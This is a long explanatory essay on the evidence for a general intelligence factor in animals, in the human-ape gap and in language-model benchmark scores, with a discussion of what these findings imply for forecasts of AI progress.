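Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In one task, a monkey found food behind the same barrier five times, then watched the experimenter hide it behind a different one and had to resist going back to the first. In another, it had to grab a swinging raisin. Every task had a positive loading on the general factor, but the loadings were small, from 0.54 for the barriers down to 0.25 for the raisin. The factor predicted which of two monkeys would do better in 64.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent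 for guessing. Random data exceeded 64.5 percent in only 2.4 percent of 10,000 simulations.

The Harvard study *Individual primates display variation in general intelligence* (2009) attributes 20 percent of the variation in the tamarins' performance to g. But the squares of the published loadings, which give the share of variation g explains in each task, average only 13 percent. The 20 percent may instead be the share captured by the first principal component, which would be about 20 percent for 11 tasks with those loadings.

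Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on four tasks. The birds had to learn arbitrary pairs of pictures, adapt when the rewarded colour changed, remember a colour for up to eight seconds and react quickly to a light. The memory task gave two scores and the others gave one each. Some of the correlations among the five scores were negative, and the analysis produced two components of similar size, neither of which had positive loadings on every score. Flaim and Blaisdell also ran the analysis without reaction time, because they couldn't separate a pigeon's decision time from its movement time. The first component then had positive loadings on every remaining score and captured 44 to 45 percent of the variance.

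They call this component "*g-like*", but the evidence is weak. Learning pairs of pictures had a loading of only 0.16 to 0.25 on it, and a second component explained another 26 to 27 percent of the variance. The sample was also very small, at about 18 birds. In a sample that size, chance correlations would typically make the first component of four unrelated scores explain around 40 percent of the variance, compared with 25 percent in a very large sample.

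In the newest study of great apes, *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), Bohn, Völter and colleagues gave six tasks to 48 apes from four species in ten sessions over a year and a half. Using these results and other tests of the same apes, they found substantial positive correlations between nonsocial tasks, such as reasoning about quantities. Social tasks, such as noticing what a person is paying attention to, did not correlate with the nonsocial tasks or with each other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, differences between individuals were fairly stable over time on most tasks, so poor measurement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bohn adds that nobody has built tests specifically for apes' minds. Amici and colleagues describe an earlier study of chimpanzees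 in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues also found that a single factor couldn't account for results across physical and social tasks.

### A low correlation and a large factor

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities in animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and they warn that misusing techniques for reducing many scores to a few can produce spurious results.

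This seems to conflict with the many reports of a large general factor. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, an article about a wild bird, gives a range of 30 to 60 percent of the variance for several recent animal studies. But much of the conflict disappears when both results are in the same units. Poirier and colleagues don't do the conversion, but the formula for the first component's share is enough. For six tests that all correlate at 0.185, the share is

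(1 + 5 × 0.185) / 6 = 0.32.

One component therefore accounts for about 32 percent of the variance, compared with 17 percent if the tests were unrelated. The ends of the confidence interval give 24 and 41 percent. The table shows the average correlation implied by each individual study's reported share, calculated by using the same formula in reverse. For the tamarins, the correlation comes from the published loadings instead.

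| Animals | Number of scores | Share of the first component | Share if scores were unrelated | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 5 | 38–43% | 20% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 17% | 0.38 |
| Tamarins | 11 | 20% | 9% | 0.12 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.25–0.27 |

Only the macaques are far above the range that Poirier and colleagues found. The 40 percent figure for mice is similar to the figure for people, but with only five tasks, much less correlation between the tasks is needed to reach it.

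If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.185 means that an animal that beats another on one test has about a 56 percent chance of beating it on a second, so an animal's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on the next. For two human tests that correlate at 0.4, the chance is about 63 percent.

The true correlations could be higher, because noisy measurements lower the observed ones. If only half of the variation on each of two tests reflects real differences between animals, the observed correlation is half the true one. An observed 0.185 would then correspond to a true 0.37, which is close to the human figure. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that noise lowered their loadings, since some of their tasks gave inconsistent results when repeated. Noise can't explain every low correlation, though. The pigeons' reaction times and their scores after later colour changes were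 both highly consistent, yet the two correlated at only 0.2 to 0.3.

Other problems push the correlations up. According to the bird article, one basic mechanism, such as learning which cue goes with a reward, could underlie every task in a set. The tasks would then correlate without measuring anything as broad as general intelligence. Most animal tests also use food as the reward, so a hungrier or bolder animal may do better on all of them.

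### Averages of different species

The case for one scale is stronger when researchers compare species. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) on abilities that ranged from tool use to memory. Genera that did better on one ability tended to do better on the others. According to Banerjee and colleagues, a single factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the pairwise comparisons, far more than the 64.5 percent for individual tamarins. (Amici and colleagues describe the 85 percent as a share of the variance, which is a different quantity.)

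*The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compared 62 primate species on social learning, deception, tool use, innovation and getting at hidden or protected food. One factor explained over 65 percent of the variance, and species that ranked high on it tended to rank high on Deaner's factor too. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the five measures, three times the figure Poirier and colleagues found. Reader and colleagues concluded that high general intelligence evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

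G would probably look stronger than g even if the two had the same cause. An average over many animals contains less noise than one animal's score, so averages correlate more strongly. Species also differ from each other much more than individuals of one species do. Banerjee and colleagues favour this wider variation as the explanation for the gap between 64.5 and 85 percent, provided that the two sets of data were about equally noisy.

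Among primates, g also correlates with brain size. *Bigger is smarter*, a 2007 news report, says that Deaner and another group of colleagues compared several brain measures with the ranking of primates and found that overall brain size predicts cognitive ability better than measures that correct for body size. Scientists had generally made that correction because large animals tend to have large brains. But Deaner did not think that raw size could explain everything. In an announcement from Grand Valley State University, he noted that elephants and whales have larger brains than people, though it is hard to imagine that they are smarter. He suspected that a large body requires some extra brain tissue, but he had data on too few species to work out how much. Brain size can therefore help to rank monkeys and apes, but nobody can use it to place whales on the same scale.

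The two primate rankings also combine results from many separate studies, which tested different species in different ways. Amici and colleagues avoided this problem by using comparable procedures. They analysed the scores of 99 animals from seven species of apes and monkeys on 17 tasks in four areas: self-control, memory, keeping track of hidden food as it moved, and choosing the cloth or string that would pull in a reward. Differences between species that held across all four areas explained 17 percent of the variance, and differences between species that were specific to one area explained another 17 percent. Overall differences between individuals explained very little. Amici and colleagues also describe another direct comparison, in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed in particular areas but not in general ability.

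Even if G is a real statistical pattern, it may not reflect a general ability. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they said that researchers still had to check, especially in primates, whether the statistical factor measures it. Among their critics, Arden and Zietsch object, much as Thomson did for people, that positive correlations between all the tests don't show that a general ability exists. Scott-Phillips and Barton call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and argue that nobody can infer from it how minds work or how they evolved.

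An analogy from anatomy supports the critics. Mammal species with heavy hearts also have heavy livers and long intestines, because all of these increase with body size, but biologists do not infer that mammals have a general organ. Separate mental skills could likewise have evolved together. Amici and colleagues suggest that group living might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy. Species that live in complex groups would then be good at both, even if the two skills shared no mechanism in the brain.

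A score that only summarizes several skills can still rank primates, as g can rank people, but the objection limits how far we can extend the ranking. If one process drives all the skills, they should appear together wherever that process does, but if they go together because the same pressures shaped them, there is no reason to expect the same combination in minds with a very different history, such as those of crows or machines.

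### Do the tests measure minds or circumstances?

In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. He called this the null hypothesis. Species perform differently on tests, but he thought the differences might come from contextual variables: how hungry the animal is, how much it wants the reward, whether it can see the test pictures properly and whether its body suits the apparatus.

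*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews three decades of later research. Its best example is a matching task. The animal sees a sample picture, then two more, and gets a reward for choosing the one that matches the sample. It can succeed by learning the rule "choose the same one" or by memorising what to do for each arrangement of pictures. Researchers find out which it did by switching to new pictures, where only the rule still works. Monkeys usually passed this test, while pigeons in the early experiments did not.

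Later experimenters made the pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which drew their attention to it, and trained them with three pictures instead of two. Two pictures make only four arrangements, which are easy to memorise, but three make 12. With both changes, pigeons did as well as monkeys when the new pictures were a colour and a shape. Both species failed when the new pictures were two shapes.

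If Macphail was right, G could be partly an artefact of test design. People design the tests, which may suit animals with hands and eyes like ours. A species with that advantage would do better on every task, so scores on the tasks would correlate. Comparing only primates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because primates also differ in their senses, hands and interest in food.

Macphail's hypothesis is very hard to refute, however. When an animal fails, someone can always attribute the failure to another contextual variable, and Macphail admitted that there is no complete list of these variables. Colombo and Scarf accept only half of the hypothesis. They found no differences in kind between nonhuman vertebrates, but they found differences of degree, mainly in how carefully an experimenter must arrange conditions before a species can show an ability.

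A monkey that learns a general rule from two pictures learns substantially more efficiently than a pigeon that needs three pictures and a reminder to look at the sample. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, the monkey would be more intelligent on this task, even though both animals end up with the same rule. The experiments show that pigeons can form such a rule, but not that they are equal to monkeys.

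### Outstanding skills in ordinary minds

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that species have too many different skills to be ranked on a single scale, whereas Macphail saw no differences in intelligence. They argue that each species evolved the abilities its way of life required, that these abilities often evolved independently of each other, and that psychologists overrate the ones that look human.

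The clearest case of an outstanding skill is the memory of some birds that store food. Clark's nutcrackers and marsh tits can remember more than 100 hiding places for several months, far beyond what an average person could do. Great tits don't store food themselves, but they can watch marsh tits hide it, memorise the location, and then steal it. So people aren't better than marsh tits at every mental task, just as they aren't better than bats at every one.

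Dogs have an uneven profile too. They are exceptionally good at communicating with people but solve physical problems about as well as other mammals and birds. Wolves can use physical clues to find hidden food in some tests where dogs fail. Dogs' social skill is also narrow, since several studies found that they cooperate poorly with each other. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools from leaves, but ravens and keas (a species of parrot) outperform them on most string-pulling puzzles. Chimpanzees do well on a wide range of tasks, but orangutans, which live mostly alone, beat them on tests of self-control. Bräuer and colleagues suggest this is because chimpanzees have to grab food before their companions do and would lose it by waiting.

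These cases rule out a scale on which a higher species is better at everything, but they don't rule out G, because a correlation allows many exceptions. Reader's results imply a correlation of 0.56, at which two species chosen at random would still rank in opposite orders on two abilities about 31 percent of the time. Striking exceptions therefore can't show how strong the general pattern is. Bräuer and colleagues also chose three species they know well instead of sampling at random.

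An outstanding skill does not always come from a separate, inherited ability. Burkart and colleagues distinguish skills that develop automatically, with fixed content, from skills that an animal learns and then practises until they become automatic. Young New Caledonian crows learn to make tools largely through their own attempts, using their parents' tools as templates, so at least part of the skill is learned. An animal with a strong general capacity to learn could become a specialist this way if it spent most of its effort on one problem. But a crow with such a capacity should also learn other things unusually well, and so far these crows don't seem especially good at learning from each other or cooperating.

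The examples also cover a much wider range of animals than the studies that found G did. Deaner and Reader ranked only primates, which have similar bodies and fairly recent common ancestors. Their results support a rough ranking from lemurs to apes, but the first step on Yudkowsky's line, from the mouse to the chimpanzee, goes beyond the animals for which anyone has shown that one factor works.

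## How sharp the human advantage is, and what it says about AI

The step from chimpanzee to human matters most to forecasters because people who expect a sudden jump in AI often treat that step as a precedent. They say general intelligence has sharp edges, a claim that can mean two things.

One claim is that generality appears abruptly, so one species has it and a close relative doesn't. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and only the human line later built cities. The other claim is that an animal may be very competent at its own tasks but fail as soon as a task changes slightly.

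One test of range is the trap task, in which an animal has to get food out of a tube by pushing it in the direction that avoids a trap in the middle. Apes, capuchin monkeys and birds of the crow family can learn this. Experimenters then move the trap so that the task looks familiar but works differently. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) reports that most chimpanzees and crows fail this version, while preschool children typically pass. Rooks and chimpanzees transfer what they have learned to a very similar tube, but not to one that looks different.

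Neither claim implies the other. A line of animals could gradually come to handle a wider range of tasks over millions of years, yet at every stage fail abruptly at tasks outside that range. Abrupt origins would be a reason to expect a jump in AI, while a sharply limited range would be a reason not to infer much from an AI system's success on familiar tasks.

The evidence for abrupt origins is also weaker than it looks, because the species in between are extinct, and the gap between two surviving species can't show how large the steps between them were. Laland and Seed note that our ancestors would have seemed less exceptional while other hominins (members of the human branch since its split from chimpanzees) were alive, even as recently as 50,000 years ago.

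### One new ability

Many researchers have tried to explain the human advantage by a single new ability. Language is the most obvious candidate. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned more than 300 signs, but trained apes rarely combine signs in a structured way. The longest recorded utterance of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was a 16-word request for an orange that used only five different words. Human two-year-olds produce grammatical sentences on many subjects.

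Another candidate is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. Most children can answer questions about another person's false belief by about age five. Laland and Seed find no unambiguous evidence that other primates can pass such a test, although chimpanzees can tell whether a person did something on purpose.

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), call these "silver bullet" theories and object that each explains too little. A special ability for grammar wouldn't explain why people are also better at mathematics, tools and social reasoning. Researchers in each field tend to name their own subject as the decisive one, and they can't all be right. A theory with a separate new ability for each subject would cover everything, but it could fit almost any finding. Animals also have some success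 in all these areas. For example, chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation.

The chimpanzees' success with tokens counts against the idea that only humans can compare relations, but it supports the idea that language explains the human advantage. If one symbol can improve a chimpanzee's reasoning about objects, tens of thousands of words could improve a child's reasoning about nearly everything. A single ability could therefore be decisive in many fields, even if other animals have a weak form of it.

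### More of the same

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in information capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They argue that this difference of degree produces differences of kind.

Their simplest example is the sequence ABAB. Suppose an animal sees the symbols one at a time. AB alone contains no repetition. After ABA, the second A might begin another AB or complete a symmetrical group with B in the middle. Only the fourth symbol shows that a pair has occurred twice, so an animal that can hold only three items in memory can't learn the rule "repeat the pair".

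Four items are also the minimum for telling some rules apart. "Repeat AB n times" and "write n As and then n Bs" both give AB when n is 1. When n is 2, they give ABAB and AABB, so no complete example shorter than four items can tell them apart. The second rule matters because it resembles how people put one clause inside another.

An animal with a smaller memory could still predict ABABAB perfectly by learning that B follows A and A follows B. But this habit would be useless when the experimenter switched to CDCD, whereas the rule "repeat the pair" would still work. Limited capacity could therefore produce skills that fail abruptly outside familiar tasks, as in the trap task.

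Cantlon and Piantadosi extended the example with a computer model that describes sequences by short programs, built from operations such as "repeat" and "pair". A sequence has a pattern if a shorter program can generate it. With a memory of fewer than four or five items, there was generally no shorter program, so even an ideal learner could only memorise the sequence. The exact threshold depends on which operations the model starts with, just as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine.

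Experiments show large differences between species in learning and memory. In a task that involves picking the odd one out of three objects, chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy, monkeys needed 3,508, and six-year-old children needed 96. Monkeys' memory for a list of items fades about three times as fast as people's, and pigeons' fades about three times as fast as monkeys'.

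Language learning fits the theory too. Researchers trained a child and a bonobo in a similar way on a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months, then followed both for nine months from the age of two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Yet the bonobo could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. He had more trouble with requests that listed two objects, such as peas and sweet potatoes, a task that depends more on memory than on grammar.

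But a limit of four items can't be the whole difference, because other primates can hold that many. Baboons reproduced sequences of four locations at better than chance. Chimpanzees that had practised for a year remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that relating four items to each other is harder than remembering where they were. But they acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly and that the result varies with the kind of information. Without an independent measure, the explanation risks becoming circular, since researchers could infer low capacity from any failure on a complex task.

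### Toddlers against apes

A third explanation is that humans are unusually able to learn from each other, and that most of their advantage comes from what earlier generations learned. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea against the view that humans have greater general intelligence. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not yet started school. The children should have led by similar amounts on physical and social tasks if humans had more of every ability, but mainly on the social tasks if humans were specially equipped to learn from others.

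| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

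The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks overall and were far ahead on social ones. The chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74 percent against 23), but the children did better on the other three causality tasks, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

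The contrast between physical and social tasks is less clear-cut than it appears from the totals. A third of the social score comes from learning from a demonstration, which was tested in only three trials. Without it, the children's social average is about 69 percent and the chimpanzees' about 49, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 20. Guessing could also produce correct answers on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which narrows the differences in physical scores.

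Age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. Equal scores on physical tasks don't show that humans and chimpanzees have equal physical reasoning, since the children would soon improve a lot. Cantlon and Piantadosi think apes can do roughly what children can until the children are about three, when children's capacity becomes greater. They explain the apes' poor social learning by the extra load of watching someone else at that person's pace. This explanation is plausible for copying a solution, but it doesn't easily explain why the children followed another person's gaze twice as often as the chimpanzees did.

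### A puzzle box in three stages

Human knowledge grows because people add to what they learn from others, a process that researchers call cumulative culture. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this process in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), using a box that opened in three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best.

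Of 35 children aged three and four, who worked in groups for two and a half hours, 15 reached the third stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey did in 53. (Some accounts leave out the one chimpanzee.) The children told each other what to do, copied each other and gave away 215 of their rewards. All 15 successful children had received some help of this kind, and none of the 11 children without help reached the third stage. Dean and colleagues attributed the children's success to teaching, imitation and generosity.

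Their study had no children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine reached the third and final stage, compared with 15 of the children in groups, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The children in groups were more likely to open at least the first stage, which 27 of them did, compared with 16 of those who worked alone. Among the children who opened the first stage, 56 percent reached the final one in both studies.

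The box therefore doesn't show that children need each other to solve a problem like this. If anything, the second study favours a difference in individual ability, because nine children working alone solved the box in minutes, while 32 of 33 chimpanzees failed to solve it in 30 hours together. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the chimpanzees, since the children had grown up among buttons and dials, and the experimenter told them there were three kinds of sticker to win.

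### Knowledge that no individual could rebuild

Problems too hard for anyone to solve alone make a better case for culture. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that people owe their success more to shared knowledge than to individual brainpower. He gives two examples in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Stranded European explorers often starved in places where local foragers had lived for thousands of years. Cassava is a root that can cause cyanide poisoning, and the people who eat it make it safe with a procedure of about ten steps that one person would be very unlikely to discover by trial and error.

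The explorers' brains were no worse than the foragers', but they lacked local knowledge, and without it their competence stopped abruptly too. Even some abilities that seem basic depend on culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that representing exact numbers, which researchers long assumed all people could do, depends on having number words, and not every language has them.

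In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that cultural evolution has also shifted much of human thinking from individuals to communities. Different people hold different parts of what a society knows, and political, legal and scientific institutions combine them into decisions. A scientist with ordinary reasoning ability can then contribute to results that nobody could reach alone.

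A simple calculation shows how a small improvement in learning from others could have a very large effect. Suppose each generation passes on a share f of its skills and invents a new ones. The number of skills then settles at

a / (1 − f).

If each generation invents one skill and passes on half of what it knows, no generation ever has more than two skills. If each passes on 90 percent, the total levels off near ten, and at 99 percent it levels off near 100. At 99 percent, reaching 50 skills takes about 69 generations, or some 1,700 years. That is slow to the people living through it but almost instantaneous compared with the six million years since the split from chimpanzees. A gradual accumulation of knowledge can therefore look like a sudden change in the species.

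Culture can't be the whole explanation, because other animals don't gain nearly as much from it. Apes that grow up with people do better on tests than other apes but remain clearly different from humans. But Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, expect that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like an ape. Nobody can test that prediction, but both cases suggest that the human advantage requires both an unusual ability to learn and a culture worth learning from.

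### Abilities that strengthen each other

Laland and Seed weigh all three explanations and conclude that no single trait accounts for the human advantage. Other species can match people at particular tasks, but none consistently outperforms them across several areas. They think people became good all-rounders because human abilities strengthen one another as a child develops, as a culture changes and as a species evolves. For instance, language makes teaching easier, and teaching spreads the skills that provide enough food for a large brain.

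They allow that humans may have greater general capacity than chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many neurons, with more connections in some regions. But they report that experiments so far provide little evidence of a vastly superior general ability. One young chimpanzee beat university students at a memory task, but other students given the same amount of practice did substantially better.

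The mutualism model of human intelligence shows how such feedback could produce a large gap without any new ability. In a simulation with 16 abilities that helped each other grow, the average level was 12 when the strength of that help was 0.05. At a strength of 0.06, the average would be 30. A species whose abilities helped each other only slightly more could end up far ahead. The model describes development in individual people, so this is an illustration and not evidence about apes.

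Laland and Seed's account fits the mixed evidence better than any single explanation. It also makes fewer definite predictions, because almost any improvement could have set off the feedback. Communication is still a good candidate for an especially important improvement, and Laland and Seed suggest that language and shared attention could have been "game changers".

### What each explanation implies for AI

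If humans owe their lead to one new ability, AI could improve for years without it and then change quickly once developers found it. Earlier progress would give little warning, and more computing power might not help. A forecaster would have to guess which ability was missing and how hard it was to build.

If capacity is the main requirement, developers can cross the threshold by building larger systems. But each kind of pattern requires a different minimum capacity, so different abilities should appear at different times. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that as language models grow, performance rises smoothly on some tasks and seems to jump on others, though researchers dispute how real the jumps are. They add that specially designed solutions for chess, speech recognition and computer vision lost out to simpler methods with more computing power. These cases suggest that progress depends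 more on general capacity than on adding a series of missing components, but they don't show that capacity is enough. The earliest computers could hold far more than four items, but they had no learning method that could find the patterns.

If the human advantage came mainly from culture, AI systems could become much more powerful together by getting better at keeping, checking and extending each other's discoveries, even if each new model were only slightly better than the last. Forecasters who tested each model only on its own would miss much of this progress.

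Feedback between abilities would make the timing hardest to predict, because progress could look gradual on every separate test and then speed up sharply once the abilities supported each other strongly enough.

### Evolution wasn't aiming at technology

All these predictions assume that the history of apes is a good guide to AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky uses that history to argue that improving a mind doesn't become steeply harder as the mind gets better. Natural selection worked slowly throughout hominin evolution. It took very roughly two million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominin, to *Homo erectus*, and very roughly another two million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If AI is similar, steady effort should continue to produce large gains, and AI systems that help with the work could speed it up.

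This argument holds only if selection for intelligence stayed about equally strong. The feedback that Laland and Seed describe suggests it may not have. Once hominins could learn valuable skills from each other, a better brain would have given a larger advantage, so selection for it would have grown stronger. Later improvements might then have evolved in the time available even if they were much harder to produce.

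Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and many people infer from this that tripling the size of an AI system might transform what it can do. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it may have left simple improvements in those abilities unused. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements earlier, which would make usefulness grow more gradually.

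Dogs bred only for speed may remain poor swimmers for a hundred generations. If breeders then start selecting for swimming, the dogs may improve very quickly. The sudden progress would come from the breeders' change of aim, not from any natural threshold in swimming. Christiano similarly points out that the skills evolution rewards can change quickly as a species and its surroundings change, whereas the AI industry as a whole will keep wanting useful systems.

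Herrmann's results fit his argument fairly well. She and her colleagues based the physical tasks on problems primates face when foraging, and toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well on them. They chose the social tasks for their importance to human culture, and toddlers did much better on those. Adults would probably beat chimpanzees on most of the physical tasks too, but by much less than they do at building aeroplanes.

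Christiano's reply is strongest against the expectation that tripling a model's size will make its usefulness jump, and weaker against surprises in particular abilities. Developers train language models largely to predict text, and many of the resulting skills are side effects that nobody selected for directly. Christiano accepts that such abrupt changes often happen within a single training run, but he doesn't expect them in the field as a whole. Companies test for usefulness and spend money on whatever is lagging, which supports his view, but they can only do this for weaknesses they know about and have some idea how to fix.

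Human evolution also had large side effects, such as the ability to prove theorems. Christiano can explain why this ability appeared late and developed quickly, but not why selection for other tasks produced it at all. The comparison between humans and apes is therefore better evidence that a mind's range of abilities can widen unexpectedly than that AI's overall usefulness will jump.

### One case, and a head start

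Only one surviving species has developed science and advanced technology, so nobody can check whether species usually do so once their brains reach a certain size. The primate rankings suggest that high general intelligence evolved separately at least four times, but only one of those lines went on to build cities. The human case is also not a random sample, because only a species that had developed science could ask the question.

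Christiano adds that the human example provides little evidence that intelligence naturally advances in jumps if his own explanation, a change in what evolution selected for, was reasonably likely to begin with. Suppose a forecaster gives the jumps view a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that jumps would certainly produce a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees, and that without jumps, the change in selection had a 50 percent chance of producing it. The gap then doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33 percent. If that chance was only 10 percent, the odds rise tenfold to 10 to 4, or 71 percent.

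Language models also differ from humans in that they learn from human writing from the beginning. If culture explains most of the human advantage, AI developers have already used much of what produced it, and they can't get the same gain from the same writing again. Further progress would have to come from using that knowledge better or from new discoveries.

AI systems may be much better than people at keeping those discoveries. A developer can copy a trained model exactly, so f in the formula for accumulated skills can be close to 1, and the stock of skills can keep growing as long as the systems find new ones. But copying doesn't make them find new skills any faster.

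## Whether AI abilities rise together

The human case can only suggest how a machine's abilities might develop, but researchers can check directly whether the abilities of existing AI systems go together. They use the same statistics as psychologists, treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others, the researchers can extract a general factor.

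Like g, this factor leaves out anything that all the test-takers do equally well or equally badly.

### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, one of the first studies of this kind. They found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Larger models did better on all three. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, did better on reasoning but worse on language modelling.

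Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the 34 tasks in that study had an average correlation of 0.56. With that average, an equally weighted total of the 34 task scores captures about 57 percent of their variance, and the first principal component captures at least that much. The study also had more tasks than models, which is too little data to settle how many factors there are.

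In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. One general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in the scores. They had expected to find separate factors like those in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model of that kind fitted the scores acceptably.

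A single factor explains even more of the variance in recent data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks covering science, programming, mathematics and the use of software tools. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with around 40 percent for g in people. Every benchmark had a correlation with that factor of between 0.77 and 0.94.

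A general factor still doesn't capture everything the benchmarks measure. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from data it had not been fitted to, a structure with only a general factor identified the correct one about 90 percent of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to about 95 percent.

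### Has the general factor weakened?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined whether the general factor changed as developers changed their methods. He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports. Only 42 percent of the model-benchmark pairs have scores, because early models came out before the newer benchmarks existed and developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 models that have scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science).

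Krakauer extracts the principal components of these scores. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it captures. The five eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first component captures about 90 percent. He also calculates an effective number of dimensions:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²),

where the λs are the eigenvalues and k is the number of benchmarks. If one component captured all the variance, d would be 1, and if all five captured the same amount, d would be 5. With Krakauer's eigenvalues,

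d = 5.03² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25.30 / 20.39 ≈ 1.24.

The five benchmarks therefore rank these models almost as a single test would.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis for each, without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
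| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer explains the peak by noting that in 2023 the leading companies were all building larger versions of much the same design, so their models improved at everything together. The companies then began to specialise. From September 2024 they released reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering, and the first component's share fell to 64 percent. He suggests that a second dimension was emerging, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a lot.

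The last period has only four models, far too few to support this. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still capture a little over 60 percent of the variance on average, by chance. A share of 64 percent is therefore what one would expect with no general factor, though it is also compatible with a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm the second dimension statistically. The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 percent, is also uncertain. With eight models in one period and seven in the next, the correlation between two benchmarks could easily drop from 0.90 to 0.73 by chance.

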